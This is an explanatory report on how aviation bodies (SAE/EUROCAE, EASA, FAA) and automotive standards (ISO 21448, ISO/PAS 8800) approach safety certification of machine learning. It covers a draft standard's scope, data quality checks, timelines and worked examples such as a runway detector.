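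The draft comes from within the aviation industry, but a regulator, EASA, supplied much of its structure and devised its two central ideas, the machine learning constituent and learning assurance. SAE Update understates the regulators' influence by calling them "authority liaisons". In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Pai (2023) describes EASA as an active participant and says that the draft aims, to some extent, to align with EASA's own guidance. The committee also drew on the Toulouse white paper, which Gabreau had helped to write, and on work about autonomous systems from the University of York.

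The committee has published one document besides its 2021 gap analysis, AIR6988. It is a 25-page taxonomy of AI techniques, numbered AIR6987 by SAE and ER-027 by EUROCAE. EUROCAE (2024) presented it as a common language for later standards. SAE International states that it is not intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations. The committee had planned to publish it in 2021 but finished it in December 2024.

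### Frozen, supervised and no higher than level C

In August 2025, the committee described Draft 7 of the standard to the FAA in a set of slides titled *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It applies to aircraft with or without a crew and to air traffic equipment on the ground. For airborne systems, it goes no higher than level C, the level for failures with major effects. Engineers must assess the hazards of the whole system, and they can't use the standard if that assessment puts the model at level A or B.

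Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. This limits what a company can sell. If a camera-based runway detector guides an aircraft to the ground in poor visibility and nobody checks it, a wrong answer could be catastrophic, so the detector needs level A. If it only gives pilots a cross-check on their other instruments, a failure might be major, and the standard covers the detector.

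Level C is a sensible place to stop because of the amount of testing required. Demonstrating the limit for catastrophic failures would take billions of failure-free hours, but the upper limit for major ones takes only 300,000. At one approach per flight hour, that is 300,000 approaches, which an airline with 1,000 flights a day makes in ten months. Flights to the same few airports wouldn't be independent tests, but collecting this much evidence is at least conceivable.

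### The layer between system and item

Aircraft makers divide an aircraft into systems, which they develop under the standard ARP4754B. They then divide each system into software items, governed by DO-178C, and hardware items, governed by DO-254. The draft adds a level between system and item, called the machine learning constituent. A constituent is one or more models and the data processing they need to run, and engineers assess it as a single unit. It can contain several items or be part of a single item.

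The extra layer is useful because engineers can miss some errors when they check each item separately. Suppose one item of the runway detector adjusts the brightness of each image and another runs the network. Both may meet their own requirements, but if the first brightens images differently from the software used in training, the network receives images unlike those it learned from. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that engineers can't verify item by item whether the installed model still matches the trained one.

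Another joint committee, S-18/WG-63, maintains ARP4754B and its companion on safety assessment, as The Air Current explains. Gabreau and colleagues list it among the groups their own committee liaises with, and according to the 2025 slides, the new standard leaves the system-level documents unchanged. Companies can therefore keep their existing procedures. But the new standard, like DO-178, does not cover unsafe assumptions in the system's hazard assessment, such as Boeing's about MCAS.

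#### How the committee chose its objectives

In 2021 Gabreau and colleagues described a method for deriving the objectives:

1. List the ways a developer could introduce an error at each stage of the work.
2. Find the worst credible effect of each error on the model, for example on its performance or explainability.
3. Write an objective that prevents or detects the error, give the reason for it, and grade it by assurance level.
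4. Write no objective for an error that has no effect on safety.

If the published standard includes those reasons, it will improve on DO-178C, whose drafters left the overall argument for their objectives unwritten.

The Toulouse group had tried to trace development errors to their effects on safety and found it intractable. The committee's method avoids the hardest part by tracing errors only to their effects on the model. Someone still has to work out, for each product, how a loss of model performance would affect the aircraft.

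### A runway detector goes through the process

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the process as W-shaped. Developers first specify, train and verify the model, then build it into the aircraft's equipment and verify it again. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) applied their reading of the draft to the first part of this process, for a camera that finds the runway during landing. Most of them worked for Airbus, SNCF or the research institutes behind the Toulouse paper.

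#### From the approach path to the image

Cappi and colleagues started by defining the operational design domain of the whole landing system as a cone in front of the runway. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the point where it aims to land, within 4 degrees of the runway's centreline, and on a slope of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. Three more ranges limit its pitch, roll and heading.

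The constituent works in three stages. The first is a network that draws a box around the runway. The second finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and the third uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from them. Cappi and colleagues dealt only with the first stage.

That network can't determine which of two parallel runways the pilots intend to use, so the team restricted the domain to positions that lie in the cone of only one runway. If two parallel runways are 230 metres apart, for example, an aircraft lined up with one of them stays within 4 degrees of the other until it is about 1.8 nautical miles away, so the crew couldn't use the detector for the first 1.2 miles of a 3-mile approach. Under the process, such restrictions go back to the system's designers, who have to accept the loss or change the design.

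Developers then translate the domain into properties of images, because the network receives only pixels. They express mist, for example, as a range of contrast. They also have to provide for abnormal inputs, which the draft sorts into types such as outliers and edge cases.

#### Checking the data

The draft calls for data quality requirements, and Cappi and colleagues examined four of them.

| Requirement | Meaning | Result for the runway images |
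|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | The source suits the purpose | The team left open whether simulated images are close enough to real ones |
| Completeness | The data cover the operating conditions | Training positions fill the cone, and the airports are spread around the world |
| Representativeness | Each parameter has its full range and the specified distribution | Training and test images are similar, but few show the runway at close range |
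| Accuracy | The labels are correct | Software calculated the runway's corners in the simulated images |

The team generated most of its images with Google Earth Studio, because labelling enough real ones would have cost too much. Google Earth Studio couldn't produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so the team narrowed the domain to clear daylight. It later added a flight simulator that could produce both. Narrowing the domain was the right response to missing data, though it shows how easily an image tool's limitations can restrict the conditions a landing system is designed for.

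The check on representativeness is the weakest. Cappi and colleagues assumed that the test set represented the domain and compared the training set with it. If the same generator makes both sets, they can match each other closely and still differ from real approaches. The cone also doesn't include the sun's position, so a dataset could fill it completely without one image taken facing a low sun. The draft calls for links in both directions between the domain and the datasets, but these would reveal missing images only for conditions that someone had thought to list.

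#### From the trained model to the aircraft

Developers choose a type of network, train it on one set of images, adjust its design using a second and keep a third for testing. Once the model meets its requirements, they write a description of it for the engineers who will build the equipment. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) calls this the ML Model Item Description. DO-178C and DO-254 then apply unchanged, much as in the level D workflow of Dmitriev and colleagues.

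Engineers train the model on powerful computers, but it has to run on a much smaller one in the aircraft. To make it fit, they may store each weight with fewer digits, so that 0.1237 becomes 0.12. Across millions of weights, such changes could move the box off the edge of the runway. The engineers therefore have to show that the installed constituent performs as well as the model that passed the tests.

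#### What the assurance level changes

The effect of a failure on safety determines which objectives apply and what evidence the developer must produce. Data quality, on which the Toulouse group was divided, is one example. Cappi and colleagues write that developers should demonstrate the quality of all the datasets, but that demonstrating it for the test set alone may be enough for less critical uses.

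That is a reasonable compromise for a level D product. Poor training data usually produce a poor model, and a good test set will reveal it. The argument weakens as the tolerable error rate falls, because rare mistakes may not appear in the test.

### Disputes over what to measure

In a message of August 2023, Pai reported an argument over whether a machine learning model has failure modes and failure rates. Engineers had long disagreed about the same question for ordinary software. A frozen network's mistakes are repeatable, so one could say it contains errors but doesn't fail at random. EASA nevertheless accepts failure rates for models in its guidance, which Pai thinks contradicts its position on software.

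The 2025 slides still seem to contain both views. A deployed model "is software" and is either correct or incorrect, yet safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The two statements are compatible if "correct" means meeting a requirement that allows for some errors. A detector required to find 99.9% of runways would then be correct even though it misses one in 1,000. In that case the standard allows an error rate, whatever the committee calls it, and safety engineers will want to use that rate in their calculations.

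More fundamentally, the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises how developers work rather than how the finished model behaves, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and to show that the deployed system meets them.

Roboff had argued for something similar in 2020, when he was chairing the SAE committee. In Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, he compared a neural network to a human pilot. Examiners require a pilot to complete flight school and then pass a check ride, a test flight with an examiner on board, but they don't study the pilot's neurons. However, a check ride takes only a few hours, and it works because people who land well in one crosswind can usually cope with another. A network may recognise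 one image and miss another that looks almost identical to a person.

The FAA's objection is stronger than it would be for ordinary software, because nobody has shown which mistakes in training lead to dangerous models. But tests of the finished model depend on the quality of the test data, which depends on the process used to collect it. A standard for level C probably needs evidence about the process as well as tests of the finished model.

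EASA worried mainly that the document would arrive too late for its own rulemaking. It would also recognise the standard only if the text served both aircraft and air traffic systems, covered the development of a constituent from end to end, and reflected a wide range of industry practice.

### Seven years of deadlines

The earliest target was autumn 2022, which Roboff announced in Aviation Week. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives one of the latest.

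| Date of announcement | Target for the first issue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Autumn 2022 | Aviation Week |
| February 2021 | 2022 | Gabreau and colleagues |
| June 2024 | Second quarter of 2025 | *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* |
| December 2024 | 2025 | EUROCAE |
| August 2025 | June 2026 | SAE International and EUROCAE |
| First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | EUROCAE |
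| December 2026 | 31 December 2026 | EUROCAE |

In mid-2020 the committee expected to publish the standard in a little over two years. More than six years later, publication was still a few weeks away. If the committee meets the latest date, the first issue will have taken seven years and four months, longer than any edition of DO-178. That date, 31 December, may only mean "by the end of the year", since EUROCAE's page gives the same date for the taxonomy, which came out on the 12th. Dmitriev and colleagues, who chose in 2021 not to wait for a new standard, judged the pace better than the committee did.

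Part of the delay comes from the consensus process. SAE Update reported "excellent progress" in resolving conflicting views by the end of 2023, when the text was at Draft 5B and the committee was preparing it for a vote. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. Discussing each one for 15 minutes would take a group 450 hours, more than 11 full working weeks, and the members are volunteers with other jobs.

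The committee then finished Draft 7, and on 1 August EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited anyone to comment on it until mid-September. This brought more extensive comments. SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. According to EUROCAE's annual report, the group achieved "strong alignment on the technical content" while working through the comments.

The draft had some influence before publication, because EASA referred to it in a rulemaking proposal on AI. But companies with products ready couldn't certify them against an unfinished text, so they had to negotiate with regulators case by case. The committee was too slow for those companies, though its standard may still help later ones, since few machine learning products had reached certification by the time the draft was mature.

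### What the first issue leaves out

The standard excludes models that keep learning in service, because every change would produce a new model to which the old test results might not apply. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. An autopilot trained this way in a simulator has no set of examples labelled with correct answers, so many of the data requirements could not be applied. In 2021 the committee planned to publish a second issue, covering other AI techniques, in 2024. EUROCAE now expects a gap analysis on reinforcement learning, an early step toward a standard, in June 2027.

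Large language models don't fit either. They learn mainly by predicting the next word in unlabelled text. Cappi and colleagues could describe a landing approach with a few ranges, but nobody can do that for everything a pilot might type or say. The first issue offers no route to certifying a conversational assistant for the cockpit, even at level D, and EUROCAE lists no planned document devoted to language models.

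The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors, which separate subgroups are studying. The human factors gap is more troubling because, below levels A and B, safety often depends on a pilot noticing that the equipment is wrong. The 737 MAX accidents showed what can happen when engineers misjudge how pilots will respond. If a runway detector is right 999 times in 1,000, its users may stop checking it. EUROCAE expects a report assessing human factors concerns by the end of 2026, but it won't be part of the standard.

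Worked examples will come even later. The committee planned to publish these use cases in 2021, but EUROCAE now gives June 2027 as the publication date for them and for a volume of supporting information. Until then, applicants and officials will have to interpret a new set of objectives with little guidance, as they did with DO-178A in 1985.

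## 2016 to 2026: aviation regulators write their own requirements for machine learning

In November 2018, nine months before the SAE and EUROCAE committee first met, the French avionics maker Thales approached EASA about a cockpit with an AI assistant, according to Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback Initial Regulatory Guidance Machine Learning Algorithms Aircraft Systems* (2021). EASA had no requirements for judging such a system, and no industry committee was writing any. EASA later published guidance before approving any products, while the FAA preferred to learn from individual products first.

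### Three properties for any technology

Both regulators had already looked for requirements that would fit any technology. In 2016 the FAA began work with NASA and industry on what became the Overarching Properties. A developer who can show that a product has all three properties has shown that it is fit for approval. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, give definitions that amount to the following:

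- **Intent**: the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete, compared with what people want from the product.
- **Correctness**: the product does what the developers have defined, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity**: any part of the product that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

The developer breaks each property down into smaller claims until evidence directly supports each one. Under DO-178C the developer can take the system's requirements as given, but to show intent the developer must defend them. Boeing's MCAS would have passed on correctness but should have failed on intent, if somebody had questioned Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

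EASA's counterpart was an "abstraction layer", a set of general objectives placed above the existing standards. It gave companies more freedom in how they developed conventional software, but it still relied on engineers writing down what the software should do.

Neither approach was enough for machine learning. A runway detector's intended behaviour is defined partly by its training images, and nobody can show that those are complete. Innocuity is even harder to show, because nobody can pick out and delete the weights behind an unwanted behaviour. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, calls innocuity the "largest challenge" for AI. The properties also don't specify what evidence would be enough, which is the main thing an applicant with a neural network needs to know.

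### EASA and Daedalean

EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020. That year it also completed "Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks", a joint project with the Zurich start-up Daedalean that used the company's camera-based landing guidance as its example. EASA considered the resulting report a first major step. A second project used Daedalean's system for detecting other aircraft. It also examined explainability and how to include neural networks in a safety assessment, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*.

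The main product of this work was learning assurance. EASA's definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues reproduce, extends development assurance to errors in a "data-driven learning process". It also requires the model to work on new data, tolerate disturbances and reach a specified level of performance, which allows some errors but limits how often they occur.

The reports also outlined the W-shaped process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, and the W adds a second V for data and training.

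EASA turned these ideas into numbered objectives in its concept papers, which are guidance for early applicants. One objective is to verify that the datasets suit the operational design domain. Another is to provide a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on the data developers used. Tight bounds can take an impractical amount of data, and researchers in the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project looked for practical methods. The project covered performance on new data, the completeness and representativeness of datasets, and robustness.

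Daedalean had a commercial interest in the result. By its own account, it proposed the concept of learning assurance that EASA used in its first guidance, and in December 2021 it applied to certify its traffic detector. The company therefore helped define the evidence it would later have to supply. But EASA made the final decision, and the objectives don't seem to have favoured Daedalean much, since it expected certification in 2023 and was still working on it in 2025.

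### Levels of AI, by the role people play

EASA published its first concept paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, in 2021 (174 pages) and the second issue, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024 (283 pages). The levels depend on how much people still do, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains their subdivisions.

| AI level | Role of the person | Example |
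|---|---|---|
| 1A | Receives help with information | A display highlights nearby aircraft |
| 1B | Receives help with a decision | A program suggests a cruising altitude |
| 2A and 2B | Oversees a system that acts | The autopilot follows a network's runway measurements while pilots watch |
| 3A | Can override the system's decisions | A drone lands itself while someone on the ground can intervene |
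| 3B | Cannot override them | An aircraft lands itself after its pilot collapses |

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also lists a level 0 for automated analysis that has no direct user interaction and no link to decisions.

The AI level is separate from the assurance level. A level 1A display could still need assurance level A if pilots had no other way of knowing the aircraft's attitude. EASA initially accepts only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service, and excludes assurance levels A and B.

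Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA doesn't lower a model's assurance level just because it is part of a larger system. This seems to count against the airport-sign reader that Dmitriev and colleagues designed, which used two level D networks for a job that required level C.

EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules or stored knowledge) and level 3. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap, and says level 3 could allow operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, or at 3B before 2050.

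### The proposed rules of November 2025

EASA applies its concept papers to a particular aircraft through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a feature that existing rules don't cover, and records the issues in certification review items. But permanent rules need a formal procedure. Under its *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*, EASA plans to amend 17 regulations or groups of rules, on subjects ranging from aircraft design to air traffic controllers' licences and ground handling.

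On 10 November 2025 EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, partly to apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. The proposal sets out general specifications for AI at levels 1 and 2. Developers would have to define the conditions of use, show that their training and test data represent those conditions, and keep the datasets independent of each other. Once the product is in service, they would have to monitor measurable indicators of its performance. EASA told Halldale that the proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system may be, and does not allow systems to learn in service.

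Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* announced a three-month consultation, but comments did not close until March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal, originally planned for 2026, is meant to connect the general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. Until then, a company with a runway detector will need requirements specific to its product.

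#### What pilots and manufacturers object to

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers. It warned against rules that could give AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach their outputs. It also wants pilots to agree collectively to any use of their flight data and to be paid for it.

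The demand about authority conflicts with EASA's level 2, which allows a system to act under human supervision. The association also wants AI certified to the same standards as everything else on board. Taken literally, that would mean DO-178C, which a neural network can meet easily only at level D. The association could more easily defend a demand for equal safety than one for identical standards.

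Bezzecchi and colleagues, from the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, fear that separate American and European requirements would force companies to certify the same product twice, at a cost that could make machine learning not worth using. Manufacturers have an interest in cheap certification, but certifying the same network twice wouldn't necessarily make it safer.

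### The FAA starts with individual products

The FAA began later. Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, writes that an advisory committee urged the agency in 2022 to work on AI assurance. In June of that year, the FAA created the post of chief scientist for AI, which Pham holds. It started writing its roadmap in May 2023 and published it in the summer of 2024. The FAA consulted EASA on the roadmap, according to the trade publication AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024).

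The FAA wants to fit AI into aviation's existing rules rather than build a framework around AI. It expects its current regulations to be adequate for "learned AI", meaning models that stay frozen in service. It treats "learning AI", which keeps changing in service, as a matter for research.

The two regulators also use different terms. EASA refers to "human-AI teaming" and "AI trustworthiness". The FAA insists that AI cannot be a copilot and avoids talking about trust in it. The FAA's reason is that if people think of a program as a colleague, they may lose track of who is responsible for it, and pilots may expect it to fail in the ways a person would.

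#### Agreement on one product at a time

The FAA uses issue papers for new techniques, to record the questions that a project raises and how the applicant will answer them. One specialist quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* said the agency wants industry to "help teach the regulator through incremental certification".

Collins Aerospace chose an easy first case, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. It replaces a conventional algorithm that takes much more computing. Pilots can ignore the network's advice, so a failure would be minor and the software only has to meet level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its data and its training, along with the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA approved in an issue paper.

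This approach tests requirements on a real product before they become general. But an agreement with one company gives others little certainty about which methods are acceptable, and the FAA acknowledges that this uncertainty keeps products off the market. It planned to turn its experience into position papers on particular uses in early 2026 and into advisory circulars at a later, unspecified date. It intends to rely on industry standards for the details where they are suitable, including the one from the SAE and EUROCAE committee. It thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical frozen models might be possible in three to five years, or 2027 to 2029.

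#### Testing the finished model

The FAA's preference for evidence about the finished model has a precedent in Europe's rules for landing in poor visibility. Luettig and colleagues describe one accepted method, in which the applicant flies at least 46 successful approaches. A system that succeeded 95% of the time would have a 0.95⁴⁶, or about 9%, chance of passing, so passing gives 90% confidence that the true success rate is above 95%. This is useful evidence of ordinary performance but far too little to rule out rare catastrophic errors.

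A monitor can guard against rare errors by switching to a simpler backup when the network's output looks wrong. The FAA's roadmap raises the question of why, if the backup can guarantee safety, it shouldn't be used all the time. For a runway detector, the answer might be that the backup abandons the landing, which is safe but doesn't get the passengers to their destination. The developer would still have to prove that the monitor switches in time.

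### A trial on cabin and emergency lights

Luettig and colleagues, at the University of Stuttgart, tried both EASA's second concept paper and the Overarching Properties on a small function called ADIMA. It identifies what someone has connected to an aircraft computer, using LEDs of four colours as a test case. In one version, the computer sends a series of currents through the device, measures the voltages and passes the resulting curve to two neural networks:

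1. An autoencoder compresses the curve into two numbers and tries to rebuild it. It has learned from normal LEDs, so a large error suggests that something else is connected.
2. If the error is small enough, a classifier identifies the LED's colour.

ADIMA needs level D for cabin lights and level A for emergency lights. In its hazard assessment, the team also warns that sending power to something other than an LED could start a fire.

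The team measured 20 LEDs of each colour 20 times, which gave 1,600 curves from only 80 LEDs. The classifier made no mistakes on the training and validation data, but it also classified every motor and every empty connection as an LED, usually with 100% confidence. The autoencoder caught these cases easily, with a typical error of 0.00006 for a healthy LED, 0.1 for an unknown device and 10 for an empty connection.

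The autoencoder had more trouble telling new LEDs from aged ones, classing 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged ones as new. The team accepted this because the aged LEDs still worked. However, its own requirement for judging an LED's health allowed only about 5% false positives and 1% false negatives. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since ageing isn't the same as failure, but an assessor would probably want a better explanation.

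A different type of green LED also turned up in the temperature tests. Its electrical signal resembled that of a blue LED, so the autoencoder didn't flag it and the system got the colour wrong. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs will miss a new object that produces a familiar signal.

#### Results under EASA's guidance

The team did not cover 13 of EASA's objectives. Some concerned plans and procedures outside the scope of the project. Seven don't apply at level D, including checking that the datasets suit the operating conditions and setting a numerical bound on performance with new data. Those are two of the hardest objectives, so the cabin version comes much closer to compliance than the emergency version. DO-178C also applies fewer objectives to less critical software.

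Luettig and colleagues nevertheless complain that the number of objectives changes little between levels A and D. They also had to place ADIMA, which recognises lamps, at AI level 3B because the crew never interacts with it. That level also covers an aircraft that lands itself with nobody able to intervene. They conclude that the guidance suits systems that advise pilots but can't fully apply to small, hidden functions.

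#### Results under the Overarching Properties

For the emergency version, the team built an argument from the three properties and marked its "defeaters", or reasons it might fail. They could not show that their list of operating conditions was complete, measure when they had enough test data, or be sure they had thought of every cause of unintended behaviour. The exercise exposed these gaps but did not fill them. A company using this method would also have to persuade the regulator to accept a custom-made argument.

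ADIMA is modest evidence about how certification would go, because no authority ruled on it and the person who collected much of the test data also did the analysis and implementation. It is stronger evidence of how hard the problem is. A single number is enough to describe the curve of these LEDs, yet the team couldn't show that it had listed all the relevant conditions, and there are far more of them for a camera in the open world.

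The FAA has since sponsored a harder test of the properties. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply them to a hypothetical aircraft that uses three cameras and neural networks to steer along the centre of the runway after touchdown. They assume level A for the sake of the research. When they scored possible examples, they gave "publishability" a weight of 9, safety criticality 1 and the maturity of existing verification evidence 0. Those weights are reasonable for developing a method of argument, but they mean that the promising results give little indication of whether anyone could supply the evidence for a real level A product.

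### How ideas moved between regulators and industry

EASA developed the concepts of learning assurance and the W-shaped process with the company Daedalean, then introduced them to the wider industry. Both appeared in EASA's concept papers and later in the industry committee's draft, ARP6983/ED-324.

The committee also contributes to EASA's guidance, along with research projects and early applicants, according to Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. EASA needs the industry standard for its rules because, as Luettig and colleagues found, its concept paper sets high-level objectives but lacks detailed guidance on how to satisfy them. Bezzecchi and colleagues urge both agencies to recognise the committee's standard as a means of compliance once it is published.

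EASA and the committee depend on each other's work, which makes the rules more practical because companies have tried to apply the concepts before they become binding. But their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since they share sources and some of the same people. The FAA, which objected to the draft's emphasis on process, is a more independent check.

### Machine learning functions approved for flight

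As of early December 2026, neither regulator appears to have approved a function based on a neural network for use in a certified aircraft. The US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) reported in October 2025 that nobody had yet certified a safety-critical AI product in civil aviation, and EASA's September 2026 summary of its work names no approved product. All known candidates whose level is public are at level C or below.

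| Function | Developer | Assurance level | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended cruising altitude | Collins Aerospace | D | FAA approved the means of compliance |
| PilotEye, traffic detection for aeroplanes | Daedalean and Avidyne | C | FAA and EASA reviewing it in 2025 |
| Ailumina Vista, traffic detection for helicopters | Daedalean | C | FAA and EASA reviewing it in 2025 |
| Runway overrun alerts | – | – | EASA expected it to come first |

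The levels given for Daedalean's products are targets and come from a promotional article, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025). Dubois made the forecast about runway overrun alerts in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, and expected traffic detection to follow. *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, by the aviation analysts CAPA, reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, thought a traffic detector might be certified early in 2026.

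A looser definition of machine learning would change the answer. The FAA says the standards for ACAS X, the newest family of collision avoidance systems, use risk models developed through machine learning. But these systems typically carry tables calculated in advance, and engineers can usefully inspect any entry, unlike the weights of a neural network.

Certification has taken longer than developers expected. Daedalean, for example, planned to have traffic detection and landing guidance certified at level C in 2023, and to move up to level B in 2024 with a system that would land the aircraft by itself in an emergency. EASA's initial guidance, however, stops at level C.

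## 2019 to 2026: machine learning standards for cars and trains

While aviation regulators were still working towards their first approval of a neural network, companies in the United States were carrying passengers in driverless cars that use neural networks to recognise their surroundings. This was possible because American law does not require an authority to approve a car model before sale. The car industry has written several standards that cover machine learning, but each company largely decides whether to follow them. On European railways, an independent assessor examines safety-critical software before it enters service, and machine learning has made much less progress there.

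### ISO 21448 and harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, but a camera system can misread a scene even when every part works. ISO published its first document on such cases, ISO/PAS 21448, in January 2019. According to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), that document met a growing demand in the industry for a safety standard that suited machine learning. The full standard, ISO 21448, followed in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from weaknesses in what a system is meant to do or how it does it.

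Suppose that a car with automatic emergency braking approaches a motorway bridge when the sun is low, and the bridge casts a dark shadow across the lane. Most dark shapes across a lane in the network's training images were vehicles, so the network classifies the shadow as an obstacle. The car brakes hard, and the car behind runs into it. The camera, computer and brakes all worked as designed, so there is no malfunction to analyse under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, the network's tendency to mistake shadows for obstacles is a functional insufficiency, and the low sun on the bridge is the triggering condition that leads to the dangerous braking.

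The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car brakes for an adult crossing in daylight, as in the tests | The car brakes for a bridge's shadow, and a test driver has reported it |
| **Unknown** | A harmless situation that nobody has considered | Another pattern that the network would misread but has never met |

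Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. For each scenario in the known group, they estimate how often it occurs and how badly it could hurt someone, change the design where the risk is too high, and test again. For the shadow, they could add images of shaded roads to the training data, or let the car brake only if its radar also detects an object. If the car then drives under bridges without braking, the scenario becomes a known safe one. Removing one hazardous scenario can create another, so engineers have to test for both. For example, a pedestrian reflects radar much more weakly than a lorry, so the radar condition could make the car miss some people.

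Unknown scenarios are harder to deal with than known ones. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for an emergency brake that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians, describes validation as a search for unknown scenarios. Developers add each one they find to the known group, and at the end they estimate how likely a car is to meet those still unknown. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that ISO 21448 relies on statistical testing for this estimate.

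Such testing has the same limits for cars as for aircraft. If test cars drive a million kilometres without an unnecessary emergency stop, the developers can say with 95% confidence that such stops happen fewer than three times per million kilometres. A million customers who each drive 15,000 kilometres a year would together drive 15 billion kilometres, so the test result would still be compatible with up to 45,000 unnecessary emergency stops a year.

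Delseny and colleagues considered the explicit treatment of unknown hazardous scenarios the original part of the standard, and noted that it allows for situations missing from the training data. This is an advance on requiring a complete specification, which nobody can write for a public road, but the method does not show when the search for unknown scenarios has gone on long enough.

#### What it leaves open for driverless cars

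The engineering society SAE grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car drives itself but may ask a person to take over. At level 4, it needs no human to take over within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the 2019 document applied only up to level 2 and acknowledged that it was probably not sufficient for higher levels.

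The 2022 edition covers more automation, but *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), by the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen, identifies a gap. Safety standards usually require a system to be safe only within stated conditions and rely on a person to keep it within them. A driverless car has no such person, so if those conditions exclude fog and the car meets a fog bank on a bridge, it has to detect that it has left them and immediately do something reasonably safe.

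*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO 21448 on more technical grounds. For level 3 and above, the standard calls for developers to break down a numerical risk limit for the whole car into performance targets for its components, but it is vague about how. The hardest part is accounting for components that fail together. Suppose the limit is one serious collision with a pedestrian in 100 million hours, and someone steps in front of the car once in 1,000 hours. The car may then miss one such pedestrian in 100,000. If the radar misses one in 100 and the camera one in 1,000, and they fail independently, the car just meets the target. But heavy rain can affect both sensors. If the radar also misses half of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the car misses one in 2,000, which is 50 times too many.

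### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in cars. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard requires. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it alongside ISO 26262 to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still applies to the rest of the electronics. The study leaves out ISO 21448 because the function doesn't use complex sensors, but an emergency braking system would need all three documents.

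The work starts with the safety argument and the requirements for the AI, before anyone trains a model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources of those requirements, including the safety requirements that the car's designers assign to the AI system, a definition of the inputs it may receive, and weaknesses found in service. If customers report false braking under bridges, developers should add a new requirement as well as patch the software.

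Datasets have their own life cycle, in which engineers specify, design, collect, check and maintain the data much as they would a program. For the emergency brake, a data requirement might call for images of bridges and gantries with the sun at every height, on both dark and pale roads. A reviewer could notice before the network is trained that the low-sun images are missing. As with the draft aviation standard, this works only if somebody thought of low sun when writing the requirement.

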